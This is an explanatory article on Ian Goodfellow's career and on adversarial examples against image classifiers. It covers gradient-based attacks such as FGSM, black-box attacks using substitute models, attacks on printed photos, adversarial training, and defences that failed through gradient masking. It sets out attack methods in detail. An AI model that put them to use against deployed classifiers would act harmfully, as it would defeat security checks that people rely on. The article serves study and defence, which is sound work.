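# Ian Goodfellow on adversarial examples and machine learning security as a safety problem

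## Who Ian Goodfellow is and what an adversarial example is

Ian Goodfellow (born 1987) is an American computer scientist who works on deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks on examples. He is best known for a method of generating images. He also helped establish that trained networks make gross mistakes on inputs that someone has slightly altered on purpose, and he argued that fixing this was part of making AI safe.

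He studied at Stanford under Andrew Ng, then took a doctorate in Montreal under Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, with a thesis dated 2014. That spring he invented generative adversarial networks (GANs) while he was supposed to be writing *Deep Learning*, the textbook he published with both supervisors in 2016. He then joined Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, moved to OpenAI, at the time a new non-profit laboratory, in March 2016, and returned to Google a year later. From 2019 to 2022 he directed machine learning in Apple's Special Projects Group. In *Spotlight on our Alumni*, a profile from the Montreal AI institute Mila, he explains that he next joined DeepMind because of its paper on controlling fusion reactors, and that he also worked there on the factual accuracy of language models. Goodfellow (2025) was still posting on Bluesky about his team's fusion work at DeepMind on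 16 October 2025. He appears to have left Google before the end of that year, and in mid-2026 his X profile described him as co-founder of a stealth startup, one that has not yet made its business public.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A neural network that classifies these images passes the numbers through several layers of arithmetic, whose adjustable constants are called weights, and computes ten probabilities, one per digit. The network returns the digit with the highest probability.

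The loss is a number that measures how badly the network did on an input with a known label. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the true label. If the network gave a handwritten 7 a 90 per cent chance of being a 7, the loss is about 0.1; at 1 per cent, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, over many examples, to lower the loss. The direction of each step comes from the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes.

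An attacker can use the same calculation to make the network fail, by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the image's 784 pixels instead. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of 784 numbers, positive where brightening a pixel would make the network do worse and negative where darkening it would. The attacker changes the pixels in the directions that increase the loss. Any software that can train a network can already compute this gradient, which is a large part of why such attacks take little effort.

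The change added to the input is called the perturbation, usually written η. Its max norm is the largest change to any single value. Researchers who use this measure set a limit, ε, on the max norm, so an ε of 0.1 allows every pixel in the image to change by 0.1 at once. The Euclidean norm of that same perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a value of 1 on both measures. Neither norm closely matches what a person would notice.

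### What GANs have to do with it

In the interview *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025), Goodfellow describes a GAN as a game between an artist and an art critic who cares only about realism. The artist is a network called the generator, which produces images, such as faces. The critic is a second network, the discriminator, which receives either a real photograph or one of the generator's fakes and estimates the probability that it is real. The discriminator is trained to give estimates close to one for photographs and close to zero for fakes, while the generator is trained to raise the estimates for its fakes. The game has an equilibrium at which the fakes are perfectly realistic and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

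The idea for GANs came out of an argument at a going-away party in Montreal. Fellow students wanted to check their generated images by comparing statistics for every triplet of pixels. Goodfellow pointed out that no graphics card had enough memory for so many triplets, and suggested letting a second network learn what to check. They thought it was hopeless to train one network inside the training of another. He went home, combined code from an earlier paper, and got recognisable digits on the first run. GANs were the leading way to make synthetic photographs for several years, though newer methods have since overtaken them, as he acknowledged to Bauman. According to Fortune's *Ian Goodfellow*, they also led to deepfake videos, a use he came to worry about.

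In a GAN, the generator and discriminator train against each other to produce a better generator. An adversarial example comes from a person attacking a network that has usually finished its training. The generator learns by following the discriminator's gradient back to the pixels of the fake image, and an attacker follows a classifier's gradient back to the pixels of a photograph in much the same way. The shared vocabulary is mostly a nuisance, though. When Goodfellow tells Bauman that "adversarial training" survives inside today's image generators, he means GAN training, but in the security literature the phrase means training a model on adversarial examples made against its current version.

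### The 2013 discovery

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave adversarial examples their name. Christian Szegedy of Google was the first of its seven authors and Goodfellow, still a doctoral student, was the sixth, so credit for the discovery belongs to the group. KIBM's short biography, *Ian Goodfellow*, calls him "an influential early researcher" on the subject, which seems about right.

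Part of the paper concerns something else, the finding that single units inside a network carry no more meaning than random combinations of units. The other part starts from an assumption that hardly anyone had thought to check. If a network classifies a photograph correctly, it ought to give the same answer when the photograph changes by too little for a person to see. To test this, the group took an image x with m pixels, a classifier f and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that produces the wrong label:

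minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The second condition only keeps the pixels within their legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they replaced it with a problem that gradients can handle:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second falls as the network's confidence in the wrong label rises. A standard optimiser called L-BFGS finds r for a given c, and a search over c balances the two terms. If the loss were convex, this method would find the smallest change exactly. Neural networks are not convex, so each r it returns is large enough to produce the wrong label, but a smaller one may exist.

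They tried it on small networks trained on MNIST, on AlexNet (a well-known classifier of photographs from the ImageNet collection), and on a network of about a billion parameters that had learned without labels from some ten million YouTube images. It worked on every image they tried. In one randomly drawn set of photographs, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion across 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise was much less effective. On MNIST, distortions of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers to 0 per cent, while random noise about sixteen times as strong, which made the digits hardly readable, still left 51 per cent of them correctly classified.

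That a network has blind spots might be an accident of how its training happened to go. The stranger claim was that different networks share them. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained networks A and B, with different layer sizes, on the first half and network C, with the same layers as A, on the second. They then built perturbations against A and fed the results to all three. These are the error rates on test digits:

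| Change to the test digits | A | B (same data as A) | C (different data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, smallest size that works (about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Made for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

The effect is real, since noise of the same size barely changes the error rate, but it is weaker than the paper's abstract might suggest. The smallest perturbations that fool A add fewer than four percentage points to the error of a network that shares none of A's training data, and only the enlarged ones raise it substantially. Results were similar for other pairs of networks trained on different halves of the data, with enlarged perturbations causing errors on 22 to 50 per cent of digits. Among different kinds of model trained on the full set,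 examples made for one two-layer network misled a larger one 6.6 per cent of the time, and examples made for the larger one misled the smaller 20.3 per cent of the time, compared with zero for larger random noise. The tendency of adversarial examples to mislead other models came to be called transferability and became a research subject of its own.

Two smaller results suggested possible remedies. Mixing freshly made adversarial examples into training brought a small network's error on ordinary digits below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent with plain weight decay and about 1.3 per cent with dropout, another way of preventing overfitting. That gain came only when the group also made adversarial examples for the hidden layers, and it was in accuracy on unaltered digits, not resistance to attack. The group also calculated an upper bound on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers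 could magnify a change in its input. The first layer's bound is 2.75 and the largest is 11. The product of all eight is roughly 790,000, so the bounds allow an invisible change to grow large enough to alter the network's answer. Because these are only upper bounds, small values would prove that no adversarial examples exist within a given distance, but large values don't show whether any exist.

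"Intriguing properties of neural networks" offers one tentative paragraph on why the blind spots exist. Adversarial inputs may be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to practically every image, much as the rational numbers take up no length on the number line but turn up next to every point on it. Goodfellow and his coauthors added that they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur. The comparison shows how a network could score well on a test set and still fail completely under attack, but it does not give a mechanism or explain why two networks trained on separate data should go wrong on the same inputs. A year later, Goodfellow proposed his own explanation, that networks are too linear.

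### What counts as one

Szegedy and colleagues used "adversarial example" to mean an image that a model classifies correctly until an imperceptible change makes the model get it wrong. The change is kept small so that the correct label stays the same. A picture of a bus still shows a bus after its pixels have shifted by one part in a hundred, so a new label must be a mistake. However, someone uploading a picture to get it past a filter can alter as much of it as they like. By 2017 Goodfellow was using a broader definition. *Attacking Machine Learning with Adversarial Examples*, a post he wrote for OpenAI with Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err, and doesn't limit the size of the change.

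Adversarial examples differ from ordinary errors because someone designs them to cause a mistake. The larger of the two-layer MNIST networks misreads 1.54 per cent of unaltered test digits, and one of those digits might look no different from one an attacker made. A test score estimates how often the network fails on digits drawn at random, but an attacker chooses inputs that make it fail. The same network can therefore be 98 per cent accurate on the test set and wrong on every input the attacker supplies.

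The word "err" makes the broader definition troublesome, because an error needs a standard, and for images the standard has always been human judgement. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, with Goodfellow again sixth of seven authors, tested whether adversarial examples could fool people too. They built perturbations that worked against ten image classifiers at once, reasoning that perturbations that transfer between many models have the best chance of transferring to a brain. They put a layer in front of each model to imitate the way the eye loses resolution away from the centre of gaze. The max norm limit was 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is plainly visible. Volunteers saw each picture for roughly 60 to 70 milliseconds, then a burst of random patterns to cut their visual processing short, and had to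 choose between two labels such as cat and dog.

When the perturbation pushed a picture towards the wrong label, accuracy dropped. Flipping the same perturbation upside down kept its size and contrast but misaligned it with the picture. This reduced accuracy less, so poorer image quality can't fully explain the drop. When the picture belonged to neither class, so that no answer was correct, volunteers leaned towards the label the perturbation favoured. The shift was modest, and people still got most of the altered cats and dogs right. The experiment tested only hurried viewers.

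Under the 2013 definition, the images in this study would hardly count as adversarial examples, because a change that sways people's answers is not imperceptible. They can count under the 2017 definition, but only if the correct answer is set by something other than a hurried viewer's judgment, such as what a person would say after a proper look or what animal was actually in front of the camera. The perturbation may also have drawn something faintly dog-like onto the cat. If so, the classifier that answers "dog" is responding to a feature that people respond to as well, and people share part of its mistake.

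The second hard case for the definition comes from *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, by Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, which ML Anthology lists under ICLR 2019. Suppose an attacker has access to a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's thousand classes and wants it to count squares instead. The attacker puts a small picture containing one to ten squares in the middle of a full-sized image and fills the border with a pattern. Gradient descent finds this pattern, which is the same for every input, while the network's weights stay fixed. A codebook agreed in advance translates the output, so that "tench" means one square and "goldfish" means two. With the right border, ImageNet classifiers counted squares almost perfectly. They classified MNIST digits with well over 90 per cent accuracy and reached roughly 60 to 70 per cent on CIFAR-10, a harder set of tiny colour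 photographs. Networks with random weights were far more difficult to repurpose, so the attack evidently relies on what the network learned in training.

The image labeled "tench" contains no fish, but it contains nothing else on ImageNet's list either, so the network had no correct label to choose. The problem is that the network is performing a stranger's task on its owner's hardware. The output is an error only when judged against the owner's purpose for the model, which can't be learned by inspecting the image.

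## Why adversarial examples exist: the linear explanation and its rivals

The 2013 experiments did not explain why such small changes do so much damage, or why networks trained on separate data misclassify the same altered images. Researchers at first mostly guessed that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed instead that networks fail because they behave too much like linear functions.

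### The linear argument

An ordinary image file discards any difference smaller than one brightness step. A classifier should therefore give the same label to two images that differ by less than one step at every pixel. Goodfellow and his coauthors began by showing that even a very simple classifier may label such images differently.

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. With w for the list of weights and x for the input, a perturbation η changes the output to

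w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The attacker wants to maximize w·η while keeping every entry of η at or below ε in magnitude. To do this, the attacker moves each input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so η = ε sign(w). With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the output shifts by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

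A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the attack shifts the output by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the output is the logarithm of the odds between two labels, that multiplies the odds by roughly 36,000. When the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03. The attacker gets nearly 400 times the effect from a change of the same size, which fits the 2013 finding that random noise did little harm.

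So far this concerns only linear models, and a deep network's output is not a weighted sum of its inputs. The argument needs the further premise that deep networks are close enough to linear. Goodfellow and his coauthors pointed out that engineers deliberately build them from parts that are linear over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. If the loss J is roughly linear around an image, its gradient plays the role of w, and the most damaging perturbation is

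η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the true label. They named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one gradient calculation, whereas the 2013 method had to run an optimiser for each image. In their best-known picture, an ε of 0.007 turns a panda into a gibbon according to GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier.

On MNIST they used a much larger ε of 0.25, reasoning that nearly all the pixels are either ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits. A linear classifier got 99.9 per cent of the altered test digits wrong. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4 per cent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. Averaging twelve such networks gave little protection, with an error of 91.1 per cent when the attack targeted all twelve.

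Goodfellow and his coauthors also tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose response fades as the input moves away from a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4 per cent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent. However, shallow RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deep ones that resisted attack did not train well. They concluded that networks are easy to fool because of the same properties that make them easy to train.

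"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used the success of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as its main evidence that deep networks are nearly linear. This evidence is suggestive, but a one-step attack only needs the gradient to point in roughly the right direction, so it could also succeed against a fairly nonlinear function.

### Training on the attacks

FGSM was cheap enough to run at every step of training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of two losses, one for the clean digit and one for the same digit altered against the network's current weights:

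½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

The network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same maximum size gave almost no protection, with errors of 86.2 per cent when every pixel moved up or down by ε and 90.4 per cent when it moved by a random amount up to ε. The linear argument predicts this because random noise has an average dot product of zero with any set of weights, so noisy digits are rarely much harder to classify than clean ones.

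The protected network's wrong answers still had an average confidence of 81.4 per cent, and stronger attacks later broke networks trained this way. But the training also improved ordinary accuracy, which mattered just as much in 2014. Error on clean digits dropped from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent. A larger network averaged 0.782 per cent over five runs, the best figure then reported for networks that do not use the arrangement of the pixels, though statistically no better than an earlier 0.79. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) improved text classifiers in a similar way, by perturbing the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network.

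### Why one attack works on many models

On the linear view, adversarial inputs fill broad regions. Any sufficiently large perturbation with a positive dot product with the gradient will work, so a perturbation made for one network has a fair chance of fooling another. If adversarial inputs were instead scattered like the rational numbers, as the 2013 group had suggested, there would be little reason to expect two networks to share them.

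Different networks also tend to give an adversarial example the same wrong label. Goodfellow and his coauthors conjectured that this happens because the networks all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data, whose weights hardly depend on which part of the data one uses. To test this, they gave adversarial digits made for a maxout network to a linear classifier and an RBF network. When both models in a pair were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6 per cent of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3 per cent of the time. The RBF network matched the linear classifier's answer 53.6 per cent of the time, which they took as a sign that it too behaves partly like a linear model. The agreement might also mean that some digits are easier to confuse than others.

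*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) measured transfer between five kinds of model, all trained on MNIST. More than 94 per cent of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models, which are linear apart from a final conversion to probabilities, compared with at least 49 per cent between deep networks. Examples made for logistic regression also fooled a support vector machine, another linear classifier, 91.43 per cent of the time, and a decision tree 87.42 per cent of the time. The deep network was the hardest target in these comparisons, with error rates between 0.82 and 38.27 per cent.

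These results only partly support the linear account. Transfer was strongest between linear models, but the decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, was the most vulnerable. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also lists transfer between models that perform different tasks, such as outlining the regions of an image and detecting objects in it.

Transfer also allows an attack on a model whose workings are hidden. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot, Jha, Goodfellow and three others, assumes an attacker who can submit inputs to the target model and see only the labels it returns. The attacker has the target label about 100 images of digits, then trains a substitute network on those labels. Next, the attacker shifts each image slightly in the direction to which the substitute's output is most sensitive, has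 the target label the new images, and trains the substitute again. After several rounds, the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target.

They tried this on a deep network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained models on its customers' data. The network misclassified 84.24 per cent of the adversarial digits at ε = 0.3. Evidently a substitute can be useful to an attacker even if it is a poor classifier. When they began with digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, the substitute classified only 67 per cent of ordinary test digits correctly, but MetaMind's network still misclassified 78.72 per cent of the adversarial digits.

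The same method, with a logistic regression substitute and only 800 queries, produced error rates of 96.19 per cent on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94 per cent on one hosted by Google. These results are less alarming than they sound, because the researchers had trained all three models themselves by uploading MNIST to the companies' services, and Amazon's turned out to be plain logistic regression. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes Google's Prediction API, which was meant for the user's own data, from its Cloud Vision service, which Google had already trained on its own data. The experiments showed that hiding a model does not protect it, but they did not break a product that the companies had trained for the public.

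In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, including Goodfellow, measured how much two models' weaknesses overlap by counting the perpendicular directions in which a digit could move and become adversarial. If each direction must have at least a fraction α of the effect of moving along the gradient, there can be at most 1/α² of them, so requiring a tenth of the effect allows up to 100. With two fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits, they found about 44 directions that fooled the first network, of which about 25 also fooled the second. With two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, they found about 15 that fooled the first, of which about 2 also fooled the second.

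They allowed a Euclidean norm of 5, which averages 0.18 per pixel and is easily visible. *PubDef* (2023) reports a related check on small colour photographs, which found some evidence that attacks lie in a low-dimensional space when the source models were trained to be robust.

### Does high dimension do the work?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the inference that small changes have a large effect because there are many inputs. They argued that the shift w·η grows with the number of inputs n, but so does the original output w·x, so the ratio between them stays the same. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Misclassifying 99 per cent of the digits required a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large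 one. Both are roughly 0.16 per pixel, so having fifty times as many inputs did not make the attack easier.

The objection is right for enlarged digits, whose extra pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, but less clearly right for images in general. If the signs of the weights bear little relation to the image, w·x grows only with √n and the attacker does gain from extra inputs. Petersen and Zech's textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2025) repeats the linear argument with a condition: for randomly directed weights in high dimensions, a small change per pixel is enough if the image has a moderate Euclidean norm. But that norm itself grows with √n when pixels keep their usual range of brightness, so the condition does little to settle the dispute.

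Tanay and Griffin also denied that linearity is sufficient. They made two classes of 100 by 100 images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise. To change how the classifier labels a black image, an attacker has to turn the right half grey and then white, at which point the image belongs to the other class. There are therefore no adversarial examples, even though the model is linear and the input has 10,000 dimensions.

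Their own explanation is that real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A classifier's boundary has to cross the sheet in the right place, but it can tilt to almost any angle without changing many answers. If it tilts far enough, it lies so close to the data that a small step off the sheet crosses it. In one of their examples, the variance of the data is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Increasing the boundary's tilt towards the low-variance direction from 10 to 90 per cent of a right angle relabels only 0.2 per cent of the data, so accuracy on a test set would hardly change.

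I find this more convincing as a correction than as a replacement, since the mathematics covers linear classifiers only.

Petersen and Zech prove a related result. When the true and learned boundaries are both linear, a correctly classified image has an adversarial example if it lies closer to the learned boundary than to the true one. An image that lies farther from the learned boundary can also have one if the two boundaries meet at a large enough angle. The number of inputs does not appear in the condition.

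### Are networks linear where the attack goes?

For years, no one directly tested the premise that deep networks are nearly linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) did so in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks divide their input space into regions, and within each region the output is exactly linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line between two inputs crosses from one region to another, and they ran it on the lines from test images to their FGSM versions.

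The lines crossed many pieces. For ordinarily trained networks in one set of comparisons, the FGSM direction had a median of 1.36 times as many creases per unit of distance as a random direction. Creases matter only if the slope changes much from piece to piece, and on average the gradient along the lines differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250 per cent. Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer creases than ordinary ones, which counts against the view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

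This is the most damaging evidence against the 2014 paper's account of deep networks, but it is compatible with a weaker version. An attack can succeed without a constant gradient if the effects of enough small changes to the input add up in the same direction. In the formula εmn, the harm depends on the size of the weights as well as on linearity, and a very linear function can be almost flat. Training against attacks may work by flattening the network around each image.

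### Geometry and useful patterns

Goodfellow himself co-wrote a paper that explains adversarial examples without relying on linearity. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, with Goodfellow as last author, trained networks to tell which of two concentric 500-dimensional spheres a point lies on. They proved that if any model, linear or not, misclassifies a small fixed fraction of a sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√n.

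The reason is that in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any equator. Suppose a model errs on one point in a thousand of a 500-dimensional sphere of radius 1. The errors are farthest from the other points when they all sit in a cap around one pole. Even then, a typical point is only about 0.14 from the nearest error, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. The networks in the experiment came close to this limit, so they were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

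On this account, the only way to increase the distance to the nearest error is to make far fewer errors. However, photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and nobody has shown that the same bound applies to them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues challenged the premise that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes too small to see. They altered each training photograph slightly so that a network gave it a randomly chosen label, then recorded that label as correct. To a person, nearly every picture is now mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on these pictures correctly classified about 63 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The perturbations must have contained patterns that help predict the labels of ordinary images, even though people don't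 use them.

This explains why adversarial examples transfer, since networks trained on similar data will learn the same useful patterns. Tramèr and colleagues had already built an example consistent with this. They added a two-pixel signal to MNIST 3s and 7s that a quadratic model could use and a linear one could not. Both models remained easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other. Not every adversarial example relies on useful patterns, however. In a 2019 reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer and teach a new network nothing useful.

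### What is left of the linear account

The calculation for linear models is correct, and it still explains why a coordinated change does so much more than noise. But the claim that linearity is the primary cause has not held up. Tanay and Griffin found a linear model that is not vulnerable to adversarial examples, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found that deep networks are highly nonlinear along the path where the argument assumes they are linear.

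The explanation of transfer, that models trained for the same task learn similar functions, has lasted better. It is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' results whether or not those functions are linear. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, still rely on it when they propose testing a model with attacks made on both similar and dissimilar substitutes. They cite the 2017 figure of about 25 shared dimensions, which came from small fully connected networks. The same experiments found about two for convolutional networks, the kind their proposal concerns.

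The cause of adversarial examples is still disputed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis attribute them to networks storing more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features overlap and interfere. In small artificial models, changing the amount of overlap changed robustness. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they showed only the reverse effect, that training for robustness reduced the overlap. If they are right, many small interferences add up to a large error, much as many small changes do in the 2014 calculation.

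## Attack, defence and why most defences failed

Any claim that a model is secure depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Early experiments on neural networks let the attacker feed pixel values straight into the classifier. An attacker whose input must pass through a camera has less control, because printing, lighting and the lens alter the image before it reaches the classifier.

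### What attackers can and need to do

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether adversarial perturbations survive being printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Google's Inception v3 classifier and printed them on an office printer. They then photographed the pages with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light and gave the cropped photos to Inception. They tested each attack on 102 randomly chosen images. With the fast gradient sign method at ε = 16, on a scale of 0 to 255, Inception correctly labelled 36.4 per cent of the photographed adversarial images and 79.8 per cent of the photographed clean ones. Accuracy on the adversarial files had been 36.3 per cent before printing, so printing and photographing them hardly weakened this attack.

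More refined attacks lost more of their effect when the images were printed and photographed. An iterative attack takes many small gradient steps and trims the perturbation back to the limit ε after each one. One version pushed each image towards the label to which Inception gave the lowest probability. At this ε, it was the strongest attack on the image files but the weakest on the photographs. It cut accuracy to 1.0 per cent on the files, but accuracy recovered to 60.0 per cent on the photographs because printing and photographing removed much of the finer perturbation.

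The attacker had full knowledge of Inception in all these measurements, so the attacks were white-box even though the images passed through a camera. Kurakin and colleagues offered only a demonstration of a black-box attack, in which a few of their printouts also fooled a phone app running a different model.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and two colleagues asked who would need an invisible change. They adopted the broad 2017 definition of an adversarial example, which allows changes of any size. In notes for a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow wrote that he had coined the term and so felt "somewhat within my rights to push a definition".

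Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television, as long as viewers can still follow the fight. A spammer can compose an image from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can show anything to its face recognition system. They thought even the popular example of a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car made little sense, because knocking the sign over is much easier.

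They also tried two crude attacks on the best MNIST defence of the time, a model that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues had trained on iterative attacks. Nobody had broken it within its own max norm limit. When they changed only background pixels, by as much as they liked, its accuracy fell to 0 per cent. When they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, they typically needed six tries to cause an error. A person could still read the digits in both cases.

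In a separate subsection of the paper, Goodfellow disagreed with his coauthors about how to judge whether a defence improves security. They held that any defence that increases errors on ordinary images should count as making a system less secure, since an attacker can submit ordinary images until one fails. Goodfellow replied that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. For example, nearly all the inputs produced by the fast gradient sign method fool an undefended network, though they are a tiny share of all possible inputs. He also defended research on small perturbations as basic science that might help security later.

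His reply is a good reason not to judge security by ordinary test error, but it does not show that the max norm is a realistic limit on attackers. The five authors agreed that the max norm was meant as a toy problem in the 2014 paper, one on which evaluation would be easy, but evaluation turned out to be the hard part.

### One-step training and gradient masking

Adversarial training had worked on MNIST in 2014, at least against the attack used in training. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) extended it to ImageNet, using 50 machines and replacing half the images in each batch with one-step adversarial versions. At ε = 16, accuracy on one-step adversarial images rose from 29.5 to 73.9 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 78.4 to 77.6 per cent. But against an iterative attack, the trained network classified only 1.5 per cent of images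 correctly, compared with 0.7 per cent for an undefended network.

Kurakin and colleagues also noticed that a network trained and tested on the fast gradient sign method did better on adversarial images than on clean ones. The method uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and its single step produces such a regular pattern that the network can learn to infer the label from it. They called this effect label leaking, and it disappeared when they used attacks that don't involve the true label. The MNIST network from 2014 also showed label leaking, though only on 79 of 10,000 digits. They therefore advised against measuring robustness with the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow had introduced two years earlier.

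There was still some hope for the ImageNet network. Iterative adversarial examples transfer poorly between models, so an attacker without access to the network might have to fall back on the one-step attacks it resisted. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, again with Goodfellow among the authors, showed that this resistance was partly an illusion. They measured these error rates at ε = 16:

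| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 after one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, using the gradient of another, undefended network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| A small random step, then one step using its own gradient | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Against the ordinary network, an attacker who uses the network's own gradient does better than one who uses another network's, as expected. Against the trained network, the attacker who uses another network's gradient does better. One-step training can reduce a network's loss in two ways. The network may become resistant to every perturbation within ε, or its loss may curve so sharply near each training image that the gradient there points in a useless direction. In the second case, damaging perturbations still exist, but the one-step attack misses them. This is gradient masking,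 in which a defence appears robust because it hides the gradients attacks rely on. An attacker can get past the sharply curved region by first taking a small random step. Tramèr and colleagues compared the effect to reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer did not want.

The remedy in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* was to generate some of the training attacks on other, already trained networks, whose gradients the new network could not distort. The best model's worst error across a range of transferred attacks was 27.0 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent after ordinary one-step training and 44.4 per cent with no defence. The method gave no real protection against iterative white-box attacks. The paper's first abstract claimed "strong robustness" to black-box attacks. A later version changed this to "stronger robustness" and added that more elaborate black-box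 attacks had since reduced the models' accuracy.

One of these models led the first round of a contest that Google Brain ran at the NIPS conference in 2017. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how teams submitted attacks and defences, which the organisers ran against each other. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reports that the eventual winners beat 106 other teams on 5,000 images that nobody had seen in advance. Their defence averaged 95.3 per cent accuracy, but according to Tramèr and colleagues it fell to 11.8 per cent on some attacks. Another team's defence, which added random noise to the image and passed it to the ensemble-trained network, never fell below 53.6 per cent. The contest ranked defences by their average accuracy, although a real attacker would pick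 whichever attack works best.

### Thermometer encoding

If networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, making the input less linear should help. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) based a defence on this idea in *Thermometer Encoding*, a paper with Goodfellow as last author. The defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They reported that the encoding, combined with adversarial training, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00 to 79.16 per cent.

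The encoding jumps from one level to the next, so it has no useful gradient. Buckman and colleagues had to design their own attack to train and test the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner presented a better one in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They ran the image forward through the real encoding but calculated the gradient as if each jump were a smooth ramp. This gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough to guide an attack over many steps.

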